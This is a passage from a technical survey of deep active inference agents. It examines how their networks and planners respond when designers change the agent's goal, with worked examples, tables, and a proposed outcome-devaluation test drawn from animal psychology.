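|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85% and 87% |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 85% and 87% |
| 2 | −10 | −9 | 0 | 85% and 87% |
| 3 | −10 | −9 | −8.1 | 85% and 87% |

The new values spread back one state per sweep, because each update uses only the state one step ahead. After three sweeps, the value estimates favour moving left everywhere, but the policy still moves right. Once the policy network has learned from the settled values, its behaviour is the mirror image of its earlier behaviour, and it moves left 87% of the time in state 2 and 85% in state 3.

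Three sweeps would also be enough without the reset, but the old reward would make some of the intermediate estimates misleading. After the second sweep, pushing against the right-hand wall in state 4 would have a better estimate (−8.1) than moving left (−7.29).

Millidge's own update is slower in one respect, because it averages over the actions the policy network would choose next. The old policy moves left from state 2 only 15% of the time, so in the second sweep the estimate for moving left from state 3 would be about −1.4 instead of −9. The old policy thus slows the training of the value network that is supposed to correct it, which is one reason to train the two together, as Millidge does.

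If values are stored in a table, new ones can move back only one state each time the frozen copy is refreshed, which is every fifty epochs on Millidge's schedule. A neural network may spread them faster, since similar states share weights, but it may also spread them to states where they are wrong. Millidge suggests using the transition network to simulate several steps ahead for each update. Three simulated steps would cover the whole corridor in one sweep, as long as someone supplied the reward for each simulated state.

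The correction leaves a good part of the agent untouched:

| Part of the agent | What to do after the reward changes |
|---|---|
| Perception network | Keep |
| Transition network | Keep |
| Stored states, actions and next states | Keep |
| Stored rewards and episode endings | Recompute |
| Value network and its frozen copy | Retrain |
| Policy network | Retrain after, or along with, the value network |

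As with the planners, the parts to keep may still have gaps for states the agent had no reason to visit under the old goal.

### How much active inference is left

With its policy network and value network, the agent closely resembles an actor-critic method. Millidge lists several differences, among them that the policy network learns from the logarithm of a softmax over the values, while an actor usually learns from the values themselves. Writing out what the policy network maximizes in a given state shows that this difference is mostly one of form:

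Σ Q(a | s) ln P(a | s) + H(Q) = −ζ Σ Q(a | s) G_φ(s, a) + H(Q) − ln Z(s)

The sums run over actions, H(Q) is the entropy of the policy, and Z(s) is the denominator of the softmax. Z(s) doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect the policy's training. The network learns to choose actions with a low EFE, with a bonus for randomness.

An ordinary actor learns from the actions it took, while Millidge's policy network learns from the value network's estimates for every available action. This helps with correction, because the policy network can shift towards an action it almost never takes once the value network gives that action a good score.

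Reinforcement learning researchers had arrived at the entropy bonus independently, through control as inference. In this approach, the designer adds a variable that marks each step as optimal or not, makes "optimal" more probable when the reward is high, and has the agent infer its actions by assuming that every step is optimal. Millidge shows that this agent maximizes reward plus the entropy of its policy. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) finds that active inference and control as inference differ mainly in how they build value into the generative model. When the preference is a reward, that difference has little effect on what the agent learns.

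*Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) likewise treats the preference term as equivalent to expected reward, and the information term as the difference between active inference and reinforcement learning. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) argues that the information term brings an agent closer to the best possible behaviour under uncertainty. But Millidge's tasks had no hidden states to learn about, and removing the term made no difference, so in practice the agent was an actor-critic method with an entropy bonus.

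Millidge's agent also lost the goal of matching a distribution. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) points out that when an agent observes the full state, its EFE is just the KL divergence between its predicted outcomes and its target distribution. The paper found that Millidge's code instead combined the reward with the squared error of the transition network's predictions, mixing the formulas for fully and partly observed tasks.

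### Agents that kept moving down

Champion and colleagues accept that Millidge's agent solves CartPole. They mainly criticize what happens when the information term has a real influence. They built their own agents one network at a time and trained them on images of a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent had to move squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. When a shape crossed the bottom edge, the agent received a reward that depended on how close the shape was to the correct corner. The agent lost a point if the shape had not crossed within 50 steps.

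The first agents tested had a value network but no policy network, and they were run with five versions of the EFE and three ways of choosing actions. Only agents trained on reward alone solved the task, and they failed when they sampled actions from a softmax. An agent trained on the full EFE almost always moved down. Its transition network made confident predictions for that action and uncertain ones for the other three.

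Champion and colleagues explain that their information term measures how far the transition network's forecast is from the encoder's later belief. An agent can reduce this distance by repeating one action until it can predict the result. Down is the best action to repeat because it earns zero on average, while an agent that repeats another action tends to run out of time and lose a point. In another test, they trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations and then added the information term. Even at 1% of its full weight, the term sharply reduced the reward the agents collected.

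The trouble may come partly from the sign of one term. In the standard EFE, a larger change of belief lowers the score, which makes the action look better. Suppose an agent forecasts two states as equally likely, and an observation changes its belief to 0.9 and 0.1. The standard term averages over the updated belief and comes to −0.37. If the average runs over the forecast instead, the term becomes a KL divergence with a plus sign and comes to +0.51, so the same observation makes the action look worse.

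The main formula that Champion and colleagues tested has this plus sign, as do van der Himst and Lanillos's formula and Millidge's 2019 derivation, although Millidge describes the term as a kind of curiosity. Millidge's thesis, which appeared before the criticism, subtracts the information gain. Champion and colleagues also tried a version that in theory rewards a drop in uncertainty, but its training failed for numerical reasons, so their experiments don't show whether the other sign would have helped.

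They then added a policy network, which made the design much like Millidge's. All but one of the fifteen agents of this kind crashed during training. The remaining agent, trained on reward alone, did no better than chance, even though it had learned to predict the images well. The journal version, *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* (2024), leaves open how deep agents should measure information. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) instead estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of networks.

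The behaviour that Champion and colleagues found is a reason to check whether such an agent is following its reward at all before trying to correct it. If someone swapped the two corners, moving down would still earn zero on average and would still be the easiest action to predict. Even if they relabelled every stored reward and retrained both networks, the agent would probably keep moving down.

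## Preferences held in a learned prior network

Millidge's agent gets its preference from a reward function outside its networks. Other designs use a prior network, which learns to output the distribution the agent expects or prefers. In some, one network both predicts the world and encodes the goal. Others learn preferences in a separate module, either from the agent's own experience or from experts. This choice largely determines how much of the agent people have to retrain when they change its goal.

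### A goal built into the agent's predictions

In *Deep Active Inference*, Ueltzhöffer (2017) trained an agent on a version of Mountain Car. The car starts at rest in the valley, at position −0.5, and has to spend the last ten of 30 time steps on the hill at position 1.0. The agent has an encoder, a transition network, a policy network, and a decoder that predicts sensor readings from the latent state.

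Ueltzhöffer reserved the first of the ten latent dimensions for the goal. The encoder always outputs a tenth of the position reading in that dimension. After step 20, the transition network predicts 0.1 there whatever the car is doing. Since 0.1 stands for position 1.0, the agent's model predicts that the car is at the goal. Both networks output a standard deviation of 0.01 for this dimension.

The agent has no EFE and makes no plans. All four networks train on variational free energy, added up over the 30 steps:

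F = Σ [KL(Q(s_t | s_{t−1}, o_t) ‖ P(s_t | s_{t−1})) − E[ln P(o_t | s_t)]]

Champion and colleagues call this sum the free action, and label the agent DAI-FA in their review of earlier designs. The goal enters through P(s_t | s_{t−1}), the transition network's prediction, although variational free energy normally contains no goal. After step 20, the reserved dimension adds 50(x − 1)² to the KL term when the car is at position x. This amount is 112.5 at each of the last ten steps if the car never leaves its starting point, and zero if it is at the goal.

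The free energy also depends on how the world responds to the agent's actions, and the agent has no equations for that response. Ueltzhöffer therefore trained it with an evolution strategy, which tries 10,000 slightly different sets of weights at each update and moves the average towards those with lower free energy. For about the first 250 updates, the agent drove straight at the slope and got stuck on the steep part. It then learned to back up to the left first, which took it higher. After 30,000 updates, which took less than 3.5 hours on one graphics card, it made a short swing to the left, drove to the goal and stayed there.

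### Expectation mixed with desire

Ueltzhöffer's transition network has to represent both how the car moves and where it ought to be, and the two can conflict. If the car is still in the valley at step 20, the network predicts that it will be at the goal position at step 21, which the car cannot reach in one step.

Champion and colleagues wanted to avoid this confusion by keeping the target separate from the model's predictions. As an example, they quote a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston that compares an agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs.

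Mixing expectation with desire can also distort perception. Suppose the goal prior and the position sensor were equally precise. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate for a car at −0.5 would be 0.25, halfway to the goal. A freely learned encoder could therefore lower the free energy by placing the car closer to the goal than it was. Ueltzhöffer's fixed encoder output prevents this in the reserved dimension, so the agent can reduce the penalty there only by driving to the goal. Champion and colleagues object that fixing this output probably moves the agent's belief further from the correct posterior. That is a fair criticism of the inference, but when the model is biased towards the goal, a belief that follows the sensor is more accurate than the correct posterior.

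The model also learns the agent's habits. The transition network doesn't receive the action as an input, so its predictions have to assume that the agent will act as it usually does. Ueltzhöffer tested the trained model by delaying the actions from a successful run by ten steps and sampling the car's positions from the model given those actions. In nine of ten samples, the car followed its usual path ten steps late. But for the first ten steps, the model predicted that the car would stay where it was, despite a strong push to the left. Ueltzhöffer suggests that the strong prior on position keeps the agent so close to one trajectory that it experiences little else, and expects a noisier environment to produce a more realistic model.

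Suppose people now want the car to stay in the valley. They can change the transition network's fixed prediction from 0.1 to −0.05, which stands for position −0.5. The policy network never receives this number, so the car still drives up the hill. Only the free energy changes, because each late step at the old goal now adds 112.5. People then have to train the agent on this new free energy until the policy changes and the transition network stops predicting a climb in the other nine dimensions.

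A goal about something other than position would take even more work. Making the car arrive slowly would mean reserving a dimension for velocity and fixing the encoder's output there too, but the car has no velocity sensor whose reading the encoder could copy. Champion and colleagues point out that the model needs changes like this for every new environment, and that some goals are hard to express this way at all. In Pac-Man, for example, the agent has to eat dots and avoid ghosts, but it observes only an image of the game.

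Ueltzhöffer also calls the hard-coded goal ad hoc and restricted, and proposes an alternative for future work. Training would sample futures from the agent's model and penalize the difference between them and a target distribution. People could then write the target separately, but the agent would still use it only in training.

### Preferences formed from experience

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) separate preferences from the world model in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. Their method, Pepper, starts with a world model that has learned, without a goal, to predict the environment. They then freeze its weights, and the agent begins to form preferences.

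In their grid experiments, the latent state has 50 dimensions, each of which takes one of 64 categories. The agent keeps a count d_i for each category and starts every count at 1. After each episode it updates them:

d_i ← d_i + α n_i

Here n_i is the number of time steps the agent spent in category i, and α is a learning rate. The expected preference for a category is its share of the total count in its dimension. The planner samples a distribution from the counts and uses it as the target in the EFE, looking 15 steps ahead. These samples vary less as the counts grow. Another version counts types of reward signal instead of latent states, but treats them like any other observation.

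The agent thus comes to prefer whatever it has experienced most. In Ueltzhöffer's model, the designer's desired outcomes are built in as expectations, whereas Pepper's agent learns its preferences from experience. *Active Inference*, the 2019 introduction, presents an earlier form of this idea, arguing that the outcomes an agent can achieve are ones that keep it viable. It also notes that such an agent may settle into a way of life that looks, to a reinforcement learning researcher, as if it were minimizing reward.

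Sajid and colleagues tested Pepper on FrozenLake, a grid of safe tiles, holes and a goal, with the reward removed. Ten agents each ran for 50 episodes of 50 steps. When the map and starting point stayed the same, the agents settled in a small patch of the grid. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they settled again, heading for one of two preferred locations depending on where they started.

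In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. The experiment used only three agents, but it illustrates the risk well because nobody had chosen grey walls as a goal. The version that counts reward signals has a similar bias, and on FrozenLake it tended to favour neutral tiles, mainly because they covered most of the map.

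Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the reward removes the designer's only clear way to control the agent. They advise against using the method where such control is needed, as in autonomous vehicles, unless someone establishes precise preferences under supervision.

### Preferences learned from experts

*Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) obtains that supervision from demonstrations. Shin and colleagues wanted to avoid fixed targets at the goal, like the Gaussian that Çatal and colleagues used for Mountain Car, because such targets give a poor score to moving away from the hill, which the car must do first to reach the goal.

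The preference network learns T(o_{t+1} | o_t), the distribution of the expert's next observation given the current one. It is trained on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations, with no record of the expert's actions. If the expert starts by moving left, the network should favour positions slightly to the left for a car at rest in the valley. For a car rolling back with enough speed, it should favour positions further right.

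The output then serves as a reward:

R_t = ln T(o_{t+1} | o_t) + information term

A second network learns from these rewards to estimate each action's EFE, using a method close to Q-learning, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest estimate. The preference network therefore affects behaviour only through training. Replacing it in a finished agent would require recomputing the rewards and retraining, as with Millidge's agent.

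Shin and colleagues averaged their results over 50 runs. On Mountain Car, agents with a fixed target at the goal learned very little, while those with the learned preference solved the task. On CartPole, the fixed target only slowed learning. The information term made no significant difference.

Shin and colleagues also compared the method with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. The two methods did about equally well on Mountain Car, and cloning did better on CartPole. On these small tasks, then, the main advantage of the preference network is that it can learn from observations alone. They also found training unstable.

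A separate module like this can still mix expectation with desire, because the expert's next observation depends on both what the expert wants and what the car can do. With a stronger engine, the car could drive straight up the hill, but the preference network would still favour backing up first. People would need new demonstrations to retrain it, even though the goal had not changed.

### Preference regret

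In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026) train robots using only five demonstrations per task and the agent's own experience. The agent's world model predicts future latent states, and a preference model predicts the states a successful attempt would pass through.

The preference model learns only from successful episodes, including the five demonstrations and, as training continues, the agent's own successes. Training pulls the preferred state at each step towards the latent state the agent or the expert reached. The model also receives a goal, which can be an instruction, a picture or a vector that it learns.

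Its output affects action in two ways. The policy network receives the preferred state as an input, along with the current state. The preferred state also changes the reward on which the policy and value networks train in imagination, that is, on futures simulated by the world model:

R = r_o − (r_p − r_o) + αH

Here r_o is the reward that the agent predicts for its own simulated state, r_p is the reward it predicts for the preferred state, and αH is a small bonus for uncertainty about the next state. The difference r_p − r_o is the "preference regret". For example, if the predicted reward is 0.4 for the agent's state and 0.9 for the preferred state, then R is −0.1 before the bonus. If the two rewards are swapped, R is 1.4. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the agent therefore follows good demonstrations but isn't limited by poor ones.

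However, the formula simplifies to 2r_o − r_p + αH. If the preferred states don't depend on what the agent does, r_p is the same for every action, and subtracting it cannot change which action is best. The preference would then shape behaviour mainly as an input to the policy, alongside a separate training term that draws the policy towards the expert's actions.

On 32 simulated tasks, the agent had the highest average success rate or tied for it, and it reached at least 94% on 24 of them. In one task, pressing a button behind a wall, it always succeeded, while an agent that combined the world-model method DreamerV3 with behavioural cloning always failed. It did poorly at inserting a peg (8% success) and at a soccer task (30%).

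On real robots, each agent trained for 125 episodes. The new agent picked up a block in 89% of attempts, compared with 81% for the DreamerV3 agent. On a reaching task, it succeeded in 34% of attempts, compared with 29% for the best alternative, a difference well within the variation between trials. These tests compare whole agents, so they don't measure the regret term's contribution separately.

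### Making a correction last

The two kinds of design need different corrections:

| Agent | What people change | What they then retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Ueltzhöffer | Fixed output of the transition network, and of the encoder if the goal concerns a new variable | All four networks |
| Sajid and colleagues | Counts | Nothing |
| Shin and colleagues | Preference network, with new demonstrations | EFE network |
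| Nguyen and colleagues | Preference model, with new demonstrations and success labels | Policy and value networks |

With a separate preference module, people can usually keep the world model, but they may find it hard to tell what the module contains. Pepper's preference on FrozenLake consists of 3,200 counts, and the table doesn't record what category 25 of a given dimension means. To find out, people would have to run examples through the encoder and see which categories they activate. In the agent of Nguyen and colleagues, preferred states share a latent space with ordinary ones, so people could try decoding the preferred states and inspecting the images.

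How long a correction lasts depends on which parts of the agent keep learning. In Ueltzhöffer's agent, the goal is a fixed number that training cannot change, so further training only brings the rest of the agent into line with it. This agent needs the most retraining after a correction, but it is also the least likely to lose its new goal. Shin and colleagues train their preference network once, before the agent starts to learn, so nothing overwrites it later. But if people add new demonstrations without removing the old ones, the network will learn a mixture of both goals.

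Pepper keeps updating its counts after every episode. Suppose each time step adds 1, and people reset one dimension's counts to 1, then set the count for the category they want to 100. That category's expected probability is 100/163, or about 61%. If the agent can reach the corresponding states, every visit raises the count and strengthens the correction. But if something blocks the way and the agent spends the next three episodes in the category it used to prefer, that category's count rises to 151 and its probability to 48%, while the probability of the category people want drops to 32%. People need to stop the updates when they edit the counts, or make the new count large enough to outweigh many episodes.

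Sajid and colleagues also tried a short-term version that discarded its accumulated preferences every five episodes. New preferences replaced old ones, and the agents explored more consistently. Such a reset would remove an unwanted preference without anyone having to find it among the counts, but it would remove a correction just as quickly.

The preference-regret agent can drift back to an old goal because it learns from its own successes. Many of its simulated tasks have 200-step episodes, so a million training steps produce 5,000 episodes. If 4,000 of these count as successes under the old goal and people add five demonstrations of a new one, the old examples outnumber the new by 800 to 1. Unless people remove the old success labels, almost all the random samples used to train the preference model will be examples of the old goal. They also have to change the test that labels new episodes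 as successes, or the agent will keep adding examples of the behaviour they wanted to correct.

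## A planner guided by a habit network: the Monte Carlo agent of Fountas and colleagues

The agents so far either use their target whenever they act or stop using it once training ends. The agent in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) combines elements of both. It plans with an explicit target, but it also trains a policy network to copy its planner, and this habit network helps select which futures the planner simulates. Correcting the target immediately changes the planner's scores, which may be enough to make the agent abandon the old goal. But the agent can plan its way to the new goal only if the search simulates a future that reaches it.

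### Three terms in the score

The agent learns from images and summarizes each one in a ten-dimensional latent state. Besides the habit network, it has an encoder, a transition network and a decoder that turns latent states back into images.

Fountas and colleagues wanted to compute the whole EFE, because earlier deep agents had simplified it. Millidge's agent, for example, learned an estimate of it instead of planning. For a single future time step, their score is:

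G = −E[ln T(o)] + (E[H(s | o)] − H(s)) + (E[H(o | s, θ)] − E[H(o | s)])

Here θ stands for the agent's network weights, H is entropy, and every forecast is conditional on the agent following the plan. The first term is the familiar preference term, and the second is the information term for hidden states, written as a difference between two entropies.

The third term rewards the agent for learning about its own model. To estimate it, the agent makes several forecasts with random units of its networks switched off, a technique called dropout, and measures how much the forecasts disagree. Suppose one forecast gives a pixel a 90% chance of being white and another gives it 10%. Each forecast has an entropy of about 0.33, and their average, 50%, has an entropy of 0.69. The term is the first entropy minus the second, or about −0.37. If both forecasts gave 90%, the term would be zero.

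Champion and colleagues object that the derivation treats the weights as random variables in the EFE but as ordinary parameters in the variational free energy. They also found discrepancies between the paper and its code. These problems affect the information terms but not the preference term.

Fountas and colleagues based the target on the reward. In their first task, the top pixels of the image display the reward, and the agent prefers images in which those pixels show a high one. A change in the rule for assigning rewards would require retraining, as it would for the reward-seeking planner of Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues. But people can also edit the target itself. They could make the agent prefer a low reward, or write a target for another part of the image, since the decoder predicts the whole image.

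### How the habit steers the search

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates one possible future at a time and stores the results in a branching tree. Each loop of the search goes as follows:

1. The search starts from the agent's belief about the current state.
2. At a state that is already in the tree, it samples an action from a softmax over the scores U(s, a), defined below.
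3. At a new state, it samples an action directly from the habit network, and the transition network predicts what follows.
4. It computes the EFE of the new part of the path, adds the result to the record of every state along the way, and raises the visit counts of those states by one.

The score that guides the search through known states is:

U(s, a) = −G̃(s, a) + c · Q(a | s) / (1 + N(s, a))

G̃(s, a) is the average EFE of the simulated paths that took action a in state s, and N(s, a) is the number of those paths. Q(a | s) is the probability that the habit network assigns to action a, and c, which Fountas and colleagues set to 1, controls the size of this bonus. The bonus directs the search first to actions that the habit network favours and shrinks as N(s, a) grows.

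The minus sign is needed because a lower EFE is better. Fountas and colleagues print a plus sign, which would steer the search towards bad plans if G̃ were the EFE as they define it. Champion and colleagues restate the formula with the minus sign. They also describe the search as always taking the action with the highest U, whereas the original paper describes sampling the action.

The agent then samples its real action with probability proportional to the visit counts. If 180 of 300 simulated paths began with a move to the left, it moves left with 60% probability. The search can stop early to save time once the most visited action's share of the visits exceeds an even share by more than a threshold. With four actions, an even share is 25%, so a threshold of 0.3 ends the search when one action has more than 55% of the visits.

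During training, the habit network learns to reproduce the agent's last action from the state in which the agent took it. Its loss is the KL divergence between its output and the planner's distribution over actions. The network never receives the preference target, so any information it contains about the preference comes from the planner's past choices.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020) called the name "habitual network" misleading, because the network never selects actions and only starts off parts of the plan. This description fits the agent in normal use, although Fountas and colleagues also ran versions in which the habit network acted alone. People who watch the agent see only the planner's choices, and cannot tell from them how much the habit network narrowed the search.

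### Sorting shapes and finding food

In the first task, object sorting, the agent has to move each shape across the bottom edge at the right place. Champion and colleagues, whose own agents kept moving down in this environment, report that the agent of Fountas and colleagues solves it. Part of the reason may be that its information terms have the standard sign.

Fountas and colleagues compared agents that used only the preference term with agents that added one or both information terms. All collected similar rewards, but the agents with information terms visited more positions and learned to predict the reward better. That wider experience should also help after a correction.

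Training took 700 learning iterations of 1,000 optimization steps each, or about 26 hours on one graphics card. In the comparison of ways to choose actions, each agent that looked one step ahead or acted from habit needed 10 hours, while each agent that used the full tree search needed about four days. The time saved by acting from habit is a reason to include a habit network.

The agent sorted best at a threshold of about 0.8. At that threshold, the published rule stops the search early only if one action has more than 105% of the visits. This is impossible, so under that rule the search always ran to its limit of 300 loops.

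The second task comes from Animal-AI, a three-dimensional environment modelled on tests of animal cognition. The agent can go forward, turn left or turn right, and must reach green objects and avoid red ones. Fountas and colleagues trained it on data generated by a simple rule of moving towards the greenest pixels. The agent performed best with only 16 loops and a threshold of about 0.1, which ends the search once one of the three actions has more than 43% of the visits. It could also continue the task when the researchers briefly cut off its view, though it did worse the longer the view was cut off.

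In the published version, Fountas and colleagues also compared this agent with three reinforcement learning methods, each trained for two million iterations. It did considerably better than DQN, a deep form of Q-learning, and A2C, an actor-critic method. It did about as well as PPO2, a policy gradient method, but its results varied much less between runs. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than a thorough benchmark, and the tasks are small by current standards.

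### The planner reads the new target, but the habit does not

Fountas and colleagues did not change the goal of a trained agent, and they list a changed task objective among the questions for future work. Their algorithm shows where such a change would cause problems.

Suppose an agent has learned to move squares to the bottom left, where they earn the highest reward. Someone then edits the target to favour the lowest reward, which squares earn at the bottom right. From the next search onwards, any simulated path that ends on the left gets a bad score. But the habit network has not changed, and it might still give "left" a probability of 0.85 and each of the other three actions 0.05.

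To find the new goal, the search has to simulate a path that leads there. If the path passes through three new states, and the agent needs to move right at each one, the probability is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

That is 1 in 8,000. If each of the 300 paths in a search independently has this chance of following the new route, the chance that at least one does is 3.7%. The search would need about 5,500 paths to raise that to 50%.

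These odds improve at states already in the tree, where the habit adds only a small bonus. If the actions have equal EFE estimates and no visits yet, the softmax over U gives "right" a probability of about 19% instead of 5%, and the disadvantage shrinks with further visits. The habit influences the search most just beyond the edge of the tree, where the search has no estimates yet.

The habit network also distorts the planner's scores. When the search tries a move to the right and reaches a new state, the habit network chooses the next simulated moves, most of which go back to the left. The planner therefore scores the first move as if the agent would then return to its old behaviour, so a correct first step can look no better than a wrong one.

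Even a path that happens to reach the new goal has a limited effect, because G̃ is an average. Suppose 15 paths begin with a move to the right, and only one reaches the goal, with an EFE 10 points lower than the rest. The average for "right" drops by 0.67, which roughly doubles the odds of choosing that action over any other in the next loop. The search needs several loops after its first success before the visit counts clearly favour the new route.

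The agent may therefore give up the old goal well before it finds the new one. The left-hand corner now scores badly, and the planner can easily detect this because the habit leads the search straight there. Someone who checked only whether the unwanted behaviour had stopped would conclude that the correction had worked.

### Widening the search

Running more loops, weakening the habit, or doing both can help the planner. The table shows the chance that at least one path follows the three-move route, again assuming that every path must pass through three new states.

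| Habit network | 16 loops | 300 loops | 3,000 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.05 for the needed action) | 0.2% | 3.7% | 31% |
| Mixed half and half with random choice (0.15) | 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| Switched off, all four actions equally likely (0.25) | 22% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Weakening the habit raises the chance far more than adding loops does. Ten times as many loops can raise it at most tenfold, but increasing the probability of each move from 0.05 to 0.25 makes the whole path 125 times as likely.

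A higher threshold also helps, because the visit counts mostly reflect the habit early in the search. In Animal-AI, if the habit gives one of the three actions a probability of 0.9 and all EFE estimates are equal, the bonus alone gives that action a 54% chance of the first visit from a known state. This is above the 43% at which the best Animal-AI setting stopped the search. Raising the threshold after a correction would prolong the search, giving the scores under the new target time to affect the counts. This would change nothing in object sorting, where the best setting already used every loop.

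Switching the habit off takes two changes. The first is to set c to zero in Fountas and colleagues' formula, which removes the bonus at known states. This parameter plays a part similar to the precision parameter that Mazzaglia and colleagues describe, which can control how much weight such searches give the prior over actions relative to the EFE. At new states, however, the search would still sample its actions from the habit network, and this is where the habit does most to keep the search from finding the new route. The second change is to replace that sampling, for example with a random choice among the actions.

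Without the habit, long routes are hard to find. If all four actions are equally likely, each path has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of following a particular six-move route, not much better than the chance of finding the three-move route under the old habit. Full tree search without a habit network has this difficulty from the start. An agent that plans this way is easier to correct, but it has to search more widely every time it acts.

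Mixing the habit with random choice is therefore a reasonable compromise, at least until the habit has caught up. Millidge and colleagues suggest a more selective approach, where the agent starts from the network's answer and refines it for the current state wherever that answer is known to be poor. Whoever changes a target knows that the network's answers have become unreliable, so they could tell the agent to plan at length until the network has retrained.

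### How the habit catches up

If the agent keeps learning after the correction, the habit network trains on the planner's new choices. This works well when the search finds the new route. Suppose the planner begins to choose the needed action 30% of the time at each state, and the habit network learns to match it. The chance that one path follows the three-move route then rises 216-fold, from 0.000125 to 0.027, so the search is more likely to find the new route and the next round of training is more effective.

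The same feedback can also preserve the old habit. If the search finds nothing better, all actions look about equally bad, and the habit's bonus tips the visit counts towards the old action. The agent takes that action, and the habit network trains on it again. People can avoid this by pausing the habit network's training until the planner reliably reaches the new goal, or by resetting the network and letting it learn from the corrected planner.

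The disagreement between habit and planner also affects the world model. The agent adjusts the precision of its transition network with a factor ω:

ω = α / (1 + exp(−(b − D)/c′)) + d

D is the KL divergence between the habit network's output and the planner's distribution, and α, b, c′ and d are constants. The more closely the two distributions agree, the higher ω is and the smaller the margin of error that training allows in the transition network's forecasts. Fountas and colleagues compare this to attention, because the agent learns familiar situations in more detail than unfamiliar ones. They also found that varying ω in this way made the latent dimensions more independent of one another, which should help people write a target for one property, such as position, without affecting another.

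With the Animal-AI constants (2, 0.5, 0.1 and 5), ω is about 7 when habit and planner agree. If a correction succeeds, the habit might give the old action a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.05, while the planner does the reverse. D is then about 2.5, ω falls to about 5, and the variance of the forecasts is 40% larger for the same network output. So for a while after a correction, the agent learns less precisely how the world behaves along the new route, which it may hardly have visited before. This could matter a lot in Animal-AI, because the training data came from a rule that always headed for green. If people then wanted the agent to seek red objects, its habit would still favor green, and its experience would come from heading for green.

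### A first guess that planning refines

A policy network can also produce a complete plan for the planner to improve. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) did this in *Control as Hybrid Inference* for continuous actions, such as how hard to push. They used the control as inference framework with a reward, so their agent has no separate target distribution.

The policy network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next action. The agent uses its world model to predict the resulting state, applies the policy network to that state, and repeats this until it has a seven-step plan. The planner then samples 500 plans around this initial plan, gives more weight to those with higher predicted reward, and shifts the plan towards them. After several rounds, the agent carries out the first action and starts planning again.

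Tschantz and colleagues illustrate the balance between policy and planner with a task in which a point must cross a square through a small hole in a wall. Early in training, the policy was uncertain and proposed a wide spread of actions, so the planner determined the result. By the end, the policy was confident and planning had a negligible effect. They describe this as a gradual change from planning to acting directly from the policy. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the combination learned faster and reached a better final score than either the policy method or a planner alone, although they acknowledge that their planner did worse than in earlier studies.

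Fountas and colleagues trained the policy on the futures the planner had simulated and rejected, as well as on the actions the agent had carried out. A planner considers hundreds of plans and executes only good ones, so a policy trained on the executed actions alone learns little about bad ones. They found that including the rejected futures was crucial. It would also help people correct the agent's goal, because they could recompute the rewards of the rejected plans, some of which may be good under the new goal.

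The planner's dependence on the first guess becomes a weakness when the goal changes. Suppose an action can range from −1 to 1. The policy's proposals have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, but the new goal requires 0.8. The best of 500 samples will usually be about three standard deviations from the mean, at about −0.65. Further rounds can move the plan closer to 0.8, as long as each small shift improves the predicted reward. If a wall separates the old route from the new one, small shifts may bring no improvement, and the plan stays close to the old route.

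The policy's confidence can't be used to detect this, because it reflects how consistently training under the old reward favoured an action and stays the same when people change the reward. Tschantz and colleagues suggest saving computation by ending the planning phase once the policy is confident enough. After a correction, an agent with this shortcut would skip planning where its old habits were strongest, so it would never compare those actions with the new goal. Robots that use a planner to choose among actions proposed by a learned policy have a similar limit.

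Tschantz and colleagues expect the balance to shift back towards planning when the environment's contingencies change. They say preliminary experiments confirmed this but give no results. Such a change alters the effect of an action, as when someone moves the hole in the wall, so the agent can discover it by acting. Changing the goal leaves the effects of actions the same, so the agent's observations may contain no sign that its policy is out of date.

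### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists face the same problem when they want to know whether an animal acts for an outcome or from habit, since both look alike while the outcome remains desirable. They use a test called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to perform an action for food, make the food undesirable in a separate setting, and then let the animal perform the action again. The action no longer produces food in this last phase, so the animal cannot learn anew that it leads to something unpleasant and has to rely on what it already knows.

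In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. Adams then taught some rats in each group to avoid the pellets by pairing the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Control rats received the injections separately from the pellets. When Adams returned the lever, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed it less than their controls if they had learned to avoid the pellets. Rats that had learned to avoid the pellets after 500 rewarded presses still pressed about as much as their controls, because longer training had made the action independent of its outcome.

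The effect of longer training is harder to show in people. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried to produce it in five experiments and failed each time. The devaluation test doesn't depend on that result, because it can reveal a habit regardless of how the habit arose.

Tschantz and colleagues see their agent as a model of this change from goal-directed to habitual action, and connect it with the hypothesis that planning and habit compete in the brain according to how uncertain each one is. The devaluation test is just as useful for engineers, because it changes only what the agent should prefer. The environment stays the same, so an agent that keeps working for the old outcome is following something other than its current target. If the environment had changed, a drop in performance could instead come from an outdated world model.

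To run the test on an agent like that of Fountas and colleagues, researchers would train it under one target, freeze all its weights, and make two copies. They would change the target in only one copy and compare how often each pursued the old outcome. Freezing the weights serves the same purpose as withholding the pellets. If the agent kept learning, success might only show that it had retrained quickly.

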